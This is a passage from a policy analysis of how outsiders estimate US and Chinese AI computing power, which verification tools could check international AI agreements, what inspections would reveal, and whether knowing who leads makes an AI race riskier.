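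Deliberate concealment makes all of these limits less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult and call the range very uncertain. China's chips would make hiding harder because they need more power for the same computing. A site with 100,000 H100e would need about 208 MW at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, but 81 MW at the ratio for Stargate Abilene, which uses recent Nvidia chips.

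### Chips with no known owner

Sales figures may help account for chips that outside observers cannot locate, since someone must have bought them. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They thought more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

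The figure of one million is a judgment. The paper doesn't calculate it, and elsewhere gives a range of "hundreds of thousands to millions". It may also not be a count of chips. The 20.2 million figure matches Epoch AI's estimate of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, and the 1.12 million figure matches the share Epoch AI gave Chinese companies. The figures are therefore probably in H100 equivalents, and the number of physical chips could be quite different.

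"Traced" here also means that ownership was estimated, not that anyone followed chips to a building. Epoch AI's estimate of who owns Nvidia's chips starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the results to fit what the companies say they spend. This is a sensible method, but a 5% error in the 15.7 million figure would be 785,000, most of the missing million.

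Even if the million unaccounted-for chips exist, they are much more likely to be spread among universities, small cloud companies and warehouses than gathered in one place. A single cluster of that size would need about 800 MW at Abilene's ratio or over 2 GW at Horinger's, and either would make it one of the largest data centers in the world. The American officials who spoke to Bloomberg knew of no smuggling network that could gather even a tenth as many chips in one place.

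The million is not a true upper limit, though, because a hidden cluster could also contain chips with a known owner, such as Alibaba, but an unknown location. The two researchers used an old figure of 15% for the share of computing power with a known location. That figure dates from when Epoch AI's database covered only 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI now puts the share at 46%.

For China the share is much lower. Epoch AI now tracks at least five Chinese sites:

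| Site | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab | 123,000 H100e |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 H100e |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 H100e |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 48,000 H100e |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 H100e |

The five sites together have 337,000 H100e. China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and may have acquired another 1.1 million in 2026. The sites hold 11% to 18% of China's computing power, depending on how many of the new chips are already in use. Most of the rest is probably used for ordinary commercial work in buildings that no public database lists. If Beijing wanted a secret project, it could take over some of that capacity more easily than collect a million chips with no known owner.

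An extra million H100e would not change the ranking. If China had all of that computing power, on top of the median estimate for smuggling, its total at the end of 2025 would have been 2.9 million, and the five American companies would still have had more than five times as much. But China's total would be about 50% larger than the current estimate, a big error for anyone measuring the gap. Fuller reporting by cloud companies would reduce this uncertainty. A register of chips by serial number and location would reduce it far more, but only the owners could supply one.

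### Who uses a known site

The owner of a data center's chips often isn't the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies, often under secret agreements, so Epoch AI labels many of its entries for owners and users "likely" or "speculative".

These labels can change without any change at the site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, on October 30 the team replaced VNET with "ByteDance (speculative)" as the owner of the chips at VNET's Ulanqab campus and named Meta as the speculative owner and user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Neither change affects a comparison between countries, since VNET and ByteDance are both Chinese. But such changes matter a great deal to someone who wants to know, for example, whether ByteDance could train a better model than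 Alibaba.

Renting computing power across borders affects the national comparison. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but don't know how much computing power its companies rent. The author knows of no cloud provider that shares this figure with the public or the US government. "Reasonably good" seems generous, because smuggling alone makes China's total uncertain by nearly a factor of two, but the point about renting is fair. ByteDance and Oracle's cluster in Southeast Asia could be larger than all five known Chinese sites combined.

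Company filings and leaks can identify a few big cloud customers, but a full list would have to come from the cloud companies' own records. ChinaTalk argues that the American government needs a "know your customer" scheme, which would make providers check and record who rents their chips. It could impose this on American companies without China's consent, but the scheme would not reveal who uses Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud services inside China.

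### What the chips are running

A site's workload is harder to discover than its user. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to match the 25 largest known training runs with the machines in their dataset. They found a plausible machine for about half of the runs and official confirmation for only about a third. These runs were all for publicly known models, and it is much harder to start with a building and discover an unannounced training run.

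The public evidence about how Ulanqab is used comes from its operator, VNET, which says that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles requests related to training. The moving fans at Horinger show that the machines are producing heat, but chips produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Measuring electricity use wouldn't distinguish the two either, because large AI sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, and either kind of work could fall in that range.

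The type of chip is a better clue. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but runs finished models about as well on some workloads. Alibaba's 32,000 H100e at Zhangbei would be roughly 220,000 H20s. That makes Zhangbei the weakest of the five known Chinese sites for training, though it could be the strongest for running some kinds of models for customers.

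Analysts usually have to infer the type of chip, and they can change their minds. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The team had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's 910C. It now thinks the site has four types, and that nearly half of the chips are Nvidia H20s. If that is right, one of Huawei's own data centers relies heavily on American chips.

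Developers could publish more about which sites they use for training. This would help observers understand past runs, but it wouldn't show what a site is doing now, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would leave it out. Checking for current or hidden runs requires access to the machines or their records. One visit wouldn't be enough, because an operator can later switch chips from serving customers to training.

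### Algorithms and intentions

Outsiders usually learn about better algorithms only after a developer has used them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, which shows how quickly the same hardware can become more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such progress to make agreements harder to enforce, because a limit on computing power would have to keep falling to cover the same abilities.

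Algorithmic progress also makes chip counts less informative over time. Suppose one country has eight times its rival's computing power, but the rival has found a method that needs only a quarter as much computing power for the same result. The effective lead is then twofold, and no satellite image or customs record would show the change.

Published papers and open-weight models reveal some of the methods AI companies use, sometimes in great detail. More papers and models would help, but a company is least likely to publish the method that gives it an advantage today. Outside observers would need access to the company's code, experiments or staff to learn that method.

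Neither better data nor access would reveal intentions directly. Construction is weak evidence of intent in China, where the central government encourages local governments to build ahead of demand. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, with subsidies to speed up construction. A surprisingly large site could be part of a national push for more powerful AI or the work of a city that wanted the subsidy.

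Plans are even weaker evidence. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed it. VNET's Ulanqab campus is part of a 10 GW project, which would provide about 4.8 million H100e at Horinger's ratio of H100e to power, more than China's estimated stock. Taking such plans literally would lead a rival to expect China to close much of the gap, but ignoring them could leave it unprepared if Huawei solved its memory shortage.

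Access to a site could show what it was used for last month, but not how it will be used next year, because leaders may not have decided. An inspector could count every H200 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong and still not know whether Beijing would let them into mainland China. Better data can at least show which plans are feasible.

### Why America is easier to see than China

Permits and company filings make American data centers easier to check than Chinese ones. The leading American developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results.

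China looks very small in the public databases. In September, Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch AI's data, included 86 sites, three of them Chinese. It attributed the small Chinese share to the limits of open sources and warned against reading the chart as a map of the world's computing power. The Chinese count has since risen to at least five of 99 sites, or about 5%.

Part of the difference comes from how Chinese organizations report their data centers. Pilz and colleagues found that official announcements often left out the type and number of chips. Some gave a speed without specifying the type of operation. Others gave the number of server racks, or one total for a zone with several campuses. Chinese-speaking researchers worked on the dataset, so language doesn't explain these gaps.

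But the difference also depends on where analysts have looked. In early 2025, the same dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20% of China's AI computing power, about the same as for the United States. Epoch AI then began its satellite work with American sites and expanded abroad later. China's low share today may partly result from that choice, in which case more work on China would raise it.

Coverage also varies widely among American companies. The dataset covered 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It covered 3% of ByteDance's comparable chips and none of Tencent's. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company that sells chips or rents them out gains from publicity, while one that uses them itself may prefer to keep competitors from knowing how many it has.

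Chinese training runs were easier to study than American ones. The team found a plausible machine for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese runs, compared with half of the largest runs worldwide. It found one for DeepSeek-V3 but none for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be because Chinese developers that publish their models say more about how they made them. Chinese analysts probably know more about American data centers than American analysts know about Chinese ones, but American analysts may know more about how the other country's models were trained.

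### How secrecy can return

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions. The US government added the companies Sugon and Phytium and several Chinese national supercomputing centers to its Entity List. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a voluntary public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions were the likely reason. American export controls on AI chips, which began that October, gave Chinese owners another reason not to publicize their systems, especially if they had smuggled chips.

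Analysts can also lose a source by citing it. Pilz and colleagues left out identifying details of the Chinese systems in their paper, as well as their method for finding them. They said that some Chinese web pages had been redacted or replaced with malware after earlier public reports cited them. They offered to share the method on request. The precaution was reasonable, but it makes the Chinese entries harder for ordinary readers to check than the American ones. Epoch AI now publishes the names and locations of Chinese sites, so analysts haven't settled on one approach.

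So far, the lost sources seem to have done limited damage. The number of Chinese systems the team could add fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024. The dataset covered 14% of an outside estimate of China's total in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These figures are reassuring only if the outside estimate is complete. If it missed the same secret machines as the dataset, coverage would look steady even while a growing share of China's computing power went undetected.

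A longer loss of sources would quickly leave observers' data out of date, because the industry is growing so fast. If the world's computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a complete list of sites would cover only 40% of the total after one year without updates, and 16% after two.

Documents are the easiest sources for a government to withhold. A government can't stop a foreign satellite from photographing Horinger, but it can stop publishing the announcements and tenders that tell analysts where to look. Analysts would then keep watching the sites they already knew about but miss new ones. Governments can also restrict people, as Beijing has done with its rules on leaving the country. After the transcript of DeepSeek's meeting with investors leaked, the company's founder had good reason to say less at the next one.

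Spreading a project across several sites would also make it harder to track. Companies already do this for ordinary reasons. Pilz and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses, but their dataset doesn't record which sites work together. If a country's sites can work together, an analyst who looks only at the largest one would underestimate how much computing power the country could use for a single model.

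Total chip sales would still set an upper limit on a country's computing power, wherever it put the chips. That check is getting weaker for China, because as it makes more of its own chips, observers will learn less about its computing power from foreign sales and customs records. Estimates of Huawei's production already differ fourfold.

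## What formal verification would add to what rivals already know

Satellite images don't show the inside of a data center, and public records rarely describe what its chips are doing. Formal verification would give rivals some of this information on agreed terms. Some verification tools would reveal more than others about who is ahead. For example, counting a country's chips reveals more than confirming that a particular chip hasn't moved.

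*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the job into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- the state has described its declared uses of AI chips accurately;
- those uses obey the rules;
- its known data centers aren't also doing undeclared work;
- it has no hidden data centers.

If all four claims are true, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. But a cheat needs only one weak point, so the scheme is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check is. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data center only 40% of the time. A careful cheat would build a hidden data center, so the scheme's overall detection rate would be 40%.

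### The tools and how ready they are

Declarations come first, because the other tools mostly exist to check them. Owners of large computing clusters would declare their chips and where they keep them, ideally in a registry that lists every chip by serial number. Users of the clusters would declare what they run. Their declarations would include model weights, training data and code, so any workable plan has to keep them confidential. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes applying the rules only to clusters with thousands of high-end chips, which would spare most universities and small companies.

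Outside estimates make it risky for a country to lie wildly about how many chips it has. If China had declared 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, when public evidence suggested 1.5 million to 2.8 million, Washington would have asked about the rest. A declaration of 2 million would have been consistent with the evidence and could still have left out several hundred thousand.

Inspections are the obvious way to check a company's chip inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how one would work for American export controls. The company first sends a list of its chips with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then visit, pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list and photograph what they find. They don't need to check every chip, because if 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60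 listed chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 100,000.

That calculation assumes the inspectors can recognize a fake. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers and had someone pose as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against those it sent in advance, looking for tampered labels, and making sure the machines work. A stronger test would make a running chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

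Even a perfect check of the list won't find chips that aren't on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. One remedy is the challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a suspicious party demand at short notice. Another is to inspect chip factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a factory's floor space and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to work out the most chips it could make. That could narrow the estimates of Huawei's production considerably.

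Some checks, such as random return requests, don't require a visit. The inspecting government names a chip by serial number, and the owner has a day or two to ship it to a nearby embassy. Data centers already replace about 0.45% of their chips each year because of faults, so a few more removals wouldn't disrupt them much. The idea seems practical for American chips in Malaysia. It seems less practical in China, where Huawei would have to send its chips to the American embassy in Beijing.

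Between inspectors' visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved or opened equipment, and the IAEA has long used both. A chip can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. This method can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and if someone extracted a chip's secret key, another computer could answer in its place.

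Other devices would monitor what the chips do. A network tap copies some of the data passing between them, and a power sensor records how much electricity they use. Inspectors would compare both with the declared work. They could also add up chip-hours, a method known as compute accounting. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its declared work needed nearly all of them, the site had little capacity left for undeclared work.

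Explaining nearly all of those chip-hours may not be enough. By the earlier estimates, if the measurements leave 5% unexplained, the operator could have trained DeepSeek-V3.2 five times, or done about a third of the training that GPT-5 may have needed. That margin of error could be tolerable for a limit on the very largest training runs but too large for a stricter limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that small margins might require a sensor or a tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

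Software can also try to classify the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. But verification needs to catch operators who try to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against them.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random, load the earlier copy, train it on the recorded data and see whether the result approximately matches the later copy. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, but it requires computers that both sides trust, and researchers are still working on ways to catch developers who fabricate records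 that pass the test.

A hash makes it harder to rewrite the records later. It is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the string, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design in which the developer hands over hashes of the model's intermediate states, and the other party later chooses which layers and steps to check. The design is meant for customers who pay a company to train a model, but the same approach could work between countries.

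Checking a declared run doesn't rule out an undeclared one in the same building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The operator would then have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Someone would presumably still have to watch the doors, since a person can carry a model out on a disk.

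Cryptography could in principle replace some of this sampling with a full mathematical proof that a computer did what its operator claims, but generating such proofs is too slow in practice. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single answer from a model with billions of parameters can take hundreds of seconds. The paper's own method is faster because it also checks only samples.

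People can reveal violations that devices miss. Inspectors could regularly interview staff in person, which would also let a potential whistleblower speak without arranging a suspicious meeting. Financial rewards may also encourage people to report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' cash.

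Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. OpenAI credited 287 people on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 300 people who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people it would be 26%. Employees' decisions wouldn't be independent, though, since they share managers and fears. A government would also pick the most loyal people for a secret project, and it may need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

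The next table combines the assessments of Ansari, Wasil and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

| Tool | What it mainly checks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where | Needs setting up, but no new science |
| On-site inspections | Declared chips and sites | Usable now, once the parties agree on standards |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
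| Timing a chip's replies | Rough location of installed chips | Working prototype |
| Network taps and power sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Basic devices exist, but the analysis needs development |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs development and trusted computers |
| Counters built into chips | Total computing done | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread |

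*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that greater access can often replace missing technology, which would partly avoid the wait for it. Inspectors who can walk around a data center every day don't need its chips to report their own location. But greater access also makes it harder for the host to protect its secrets. The tools that are ready tend to be intrusive, and the ones that would reveal least about the host need years of work, so an agreement signed next month would have to depend mainly on people.

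### What rivals would learn

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size. China could comply whether it had 1.5 million or 2.8 million H100e. Washington would learn a lot about China's standing from an exact count, but very little about whether China was keeping the agreement. A good check on China's training runs could provide strong evidence of whether it was complying while revealing very little about its standing.

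Verifying compliance with an agreement overlaps with measuring a country's AI standing if the agreement limits part of that standing, such as the country's total number of chips. Even then, inspectors might be able to confirm that China was below a limit of 3 million chips without publishing how far below.

This table shows how much verification could add for each part of national AI standing, with compliance at the end for comparison. The last column compares what verification could reveal with what is publicly known, so it may overstate what would be new to an intelligence agency.

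| Part of national standing | What outsiders already know | What verification could reveal | How new it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing stock | The ranking, and China's total to within about a factor of two | An exact count of declared chips | Fairly new for China, less so for the United States |
| Largest single site | The power of known sites, usually to within a factor of 1.4, but often not the chips | Number and type of chips | Little for power, more for chips |
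| Growth rate | Construction, plans and disputed production estimates | Factory output and new deliveries | Fairly new, especially for Huawei |
| Best released model | Its abilities, from direct testing | Perhaps how much computing went into it | Very little |
| Best internal model | Occasional leaks and published tests | Its existence and test results | Very new, if the parties disclose the results |
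| Research efficiency | Rough guesses from released models | Methods, code and computing used per model | Very new, and the most damaging to disclose |
| Intentions | Guesses from spending and policy | Past compliance, but no future plans | Slight |
| *Compliance with limits on training* | Almost nothing about secret runs | Whether inspectors found a violation | Very new |

Inspection would add almost nothing to what rivals know about released models, and countries have little reason to fear that it would reveal their rank in computing power. They have more reason to worry about internal models and research methods. A laboratory that is behind its rivals in chips could be ahead in methods, and careless inspectors could give that advantage away. But an agreement can work without publishing these details, since it mainly requires the information in the last row of the table.

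### When a finding is worth having

New information can be interesting without being useful. Decision theorists measure its usefulness by the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

Value of information = Σ [probability of a finding × value of the best choice after that finding] − value of the best choice without it

The Σ means adding up the results for every possible finding. If the state's best choice is the same after all of them, the two sides of the subtraction are equal and the information is worth nothing.

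Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is hiding a violation. It will restrain its own AI program only if that chance is below 3%. Inspectors would find a violation 80% of the time if there were one, and they would never raise a false alarm.

In 1,000 such cases, the rival is cheating in 50, and the inspectors catch it in 40 and miss it in ten. In the other 950, the rival is honest and the result is clean. Ten of the 960 clean results therefore conceal a violation, so a clean result lowers the chance that the rival is cheating from 5% to about 1%, and the state will now hold back instead of carrying on at full speed as it was going to.

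Suppose carrying on scores zero, while restraint gains three points if the rival is honest and loses 97 if it is cheating. The two choices are then equally good when the chance of cheating is exactly 3%. Without an inspection, restraint would lose two points on average, so the state carries on and scores zero. An inspection has a 96% chance of a clean result, after which restraint gains 1.96 points on average. If the inspectors find a violation, the state carries on and scores zero. The inspection is therefore worth 0.96 × 1.96, or about 1.9 points, before subtracting its cost. An inspection that never missed a violation would be worth 2.85 points.

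Suppose instead that the state gets an exact count of its rival's known chips. It learns that China has 2.1 million H100e, not 1.9 million. It still thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden violation and still carries on, so the count has no value for this decision.

A count can still matter if it bears on compliance. If factory and import records showed 2.5 million H100e but the declared sites held only 2.1 million, the missing 400,000 would be a good reason to raise that 5%. A more exact total could also change other decisions, such as how strictly to control exports.

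If inspections caught only 40% of violations, a clean result would lower the chance of a violation to 3.06%, just above the 3% needed to change the state's mind. The scheme with a 40% chance of finding a hidden data center would therefore be useless to this state, however good its other checks were. A more suspicious state would need better inspections. If it began with a 20% suspicion, a clean result from inspections that caught 80% of violations would leave it at almost 5%, and inspections would have to catch about 88% to bring it below 3%.

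False alarms would hardly weaken a clean result, but they would make an alarm much harder to interpret. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest rival 5% of the time, more than half of all alarms would be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests gradual responses to ambiguous evidence, such as asking for an explanation, investigating further or demanding that a site pause its work.

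The percentages here are illustrative. Nobody has tested AI inspections against a state determined to cheat, so a government would have to guess how often its inspections would catch cheating. It might guess too high after a few inspections found no violations, since compliance and successful cheating would both produce that result.

### Confirming compliance without revealing the rest

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because checking compliance can also expose a state's secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains in its account of their work that an ideal check would reveal only whether a state was complying.

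Nuclear inspectors have come close to this with warheads, whose designs are among a state's best-kept secrets. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors could confirm the number of warhead-carrying vehicles on a missile. The host could keep the vehicles covered. Inspectors could count objects this way, but not prove that they were real warheads. For that, physicists developed radiation detectors with an "information barrier", which keeps the secret measurement inside the machine and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002, but no arms treaty has used it to identify warheads.

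The nearest equivalent in AI is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the result. To protect its secrets, the host controls the room and everything that leaves it. The host loads a model, the inspectors run the agreed test, and only a short answer such as "pass" comes out. The room may need metal shielding to keep the computers from leaking information by radio.

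Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent chips, is meant to do the same thing without the guarded room. Both sides encrypt their data so that it can be used only by one program they have both read in advance. The chip runs the program and signs the answer. UK AISI has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

These designs can hide model details, and similar ones can hide other things:

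- **Workloads.** Hashes let an operator commit itself to a record of its work without showing it to anyone. Inspectors open only the parts they choose to check, preferably inside a trusted cluster.
- **Locations.** Timing a chip's replies can show that it is in the right region without giving its address.
- **Totals.** A state could submit its chip registry as a list of hashes, padded with blank entries to disguise the length. Inspectors would open a random sample, and a trusted cluster could compare the full list with production records and report only whether they matched.

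Another option is to make prohibited work impractical instead of monitoring what the chips compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. They could answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. However, developers are learning to train over slow connections. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small compared with leading ones, but a rule based on slow cables could become less effective as training methods improve.

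The difficulty of trusting the hardware is a bigger obstacle. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024. Such flaws can be impossible to fix after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust security features designed by Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Ansari adds that Confidential Computing doesn't yet work across the many chips of a large training run, although that claim rests on a 2024 source and Nvidia had said it planned to add the feature.

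A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a specific figure. If inspectors may ask whether China has more than 2 million H100e, then whether it has more than 1.5 million, and so on, twenty answers are enough to pick one number out of a million. The parties therefore need to settle the questions in advance. Daley pointed out that a rival can learn from even a single "pass" by combining it with satellite images and hiring data.

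The warhead precedent doesn't solve these problems, because a warhead is the same object the day after an inspection, whereas an operator can give a chip new work in seconds, and there are millions of chips. The precedent does show that two hostile governments can design a measurement together while hiding the warhead's details from each other, and that a clever design can go unused for decades.

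### Attack and theft

A rival could use a declaration that lists every site as a target list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that states could protect data centers with deterrence and physical shielding.

That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a missile attack, but a weaker one to the fear of sabotage. Both superpowers expected a strike on a nuclear base to bring retaliation. A fire at a substation or a cyberattack on a cooling system might not bring any, especially if nobody could prove who did it. Data centers are also easier to damage than missile silos, and some plans would make them better targets. Several of the proposals surveyed by Koopmanschap and Barten include monitoring chips where they are installed, but one would gather them into a smaller number of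 monitored facilities. According to the survey, an operator could then cut the power to a whole facility from one place. That single point of control would also attract saboteurs.

How much a declaration adds to this danger depends on what the attacker already knows. The locations of Horinger and Colossus 2 are public, so declaring them would make almost no difference. But the five Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database hold less than a fifth of China's computing power. A full list of sites would therefore give away more about China than about the United States, unless American intelligence already had most of it. As a compromise, countries could declare regions and totals first and give an exact address only when inspectors select a site. A determined rival could still collect addresses one visit at a time, but this would take years.

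Theft is a greater concern for declarations of use than for lists of buildings, because declarations of use contain the models themselves. Limiting how much data can leave a trusted cluster protects large files very effectively. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copying it out at a kilobyte a day would take more than 2 million years. But an idea for a better training method might fit in the first day's kilobyte, or in an inspector's memory, so hosts would also need to keep inspectors away from code and whiteboards.

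The monitoring devices could themselves be used for spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides use the same simple, open design, take apart a random sample to look for additions, and keep the devices off the internet. Nuclear inspections limit the same risk from inspectors by having the host's representatives accompany them throughout the visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that such preparations could reduce most security worries about AI verification to a level that states managed in nuclear agreements. That seems plausible for visits and site lists, but for checks on models and code it depends on privacy-preserving tools that engineers have not yet finished.

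Chips that shut themselves down when they detect a violation would create a new risk. Anyone who stole or misused the authority to disable them could stop a country's AI industry without a physical attack. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, but it would also let any one of them block a justified shutdown. Devices that can report a violation but can't turn anything off would be safer for an agreement between rivals.

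## Whether knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

A government that learns its rival is close behind might cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while one that learns it is far ahead might slow down. Economists and political scientists who have modeled such races mathematically disagree about whether more information about who is ahead raises or lowers the risk.

### A race in which information can be dangerous

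The best-known version of the worry comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

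Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so with an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

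Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, races in which each team knows only its own (private information), and races in which all teams know everyone's (public information).

Suppose two teams are racing, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1. With no information, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by only about five percentage points. That isn't worth the extra risk of disaster, so both teams choose complete safety.

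When each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, while a weak one accepts more risk to improve its chances.

When the teams' capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0, and the laggard can beat it with a safety level just under 0.4. The leader therefore has to keep cutting its safety level to 0.1, which wins the race but leaves a 90% chance of disaster. The laggard could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain.

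| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Public information makes the close race between strong teams far more dangerous and the other two somewhat safer, so the average danger rises.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but their formulas don't always support this. If maximum capability and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. The number of teams also matters, since with five teams and the original settings, the risk is about 67% whether information is private or public.

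Much of the danger comes from the assumption that winning is worth almost everything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build an AI as capable as the best human experts could dominate the rest. If they are right, enmity in the model should be lower. Halving it in the two-team example cuts the risk when information is public from 42% to 23%.

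The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that the team with the higher score always wins, and that each team chooses its safety level only once. The teams can't make an agreement or react to what a rival does. Governments already have rough estimates of each other's standing, and inspection would make those estimates more precise. None of the model's three conditions represents that change.

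### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the higher score always wins. They add a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, to a similar race between two states:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. The same lead gives a 77% chance at a decisiveness of 6 and a 98% chance at 20.

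Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In one illustration, the order switches at a decisiveness of 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners helps a state little even in a close race, so learning that the race is close does less harm. States that learn they are far apart still compete less.

Public information may do little harm even in a highly decisive race. With the settings of that illustration, the formulas for a race that the better team always wins give a 49% risk of disaster under either condition.

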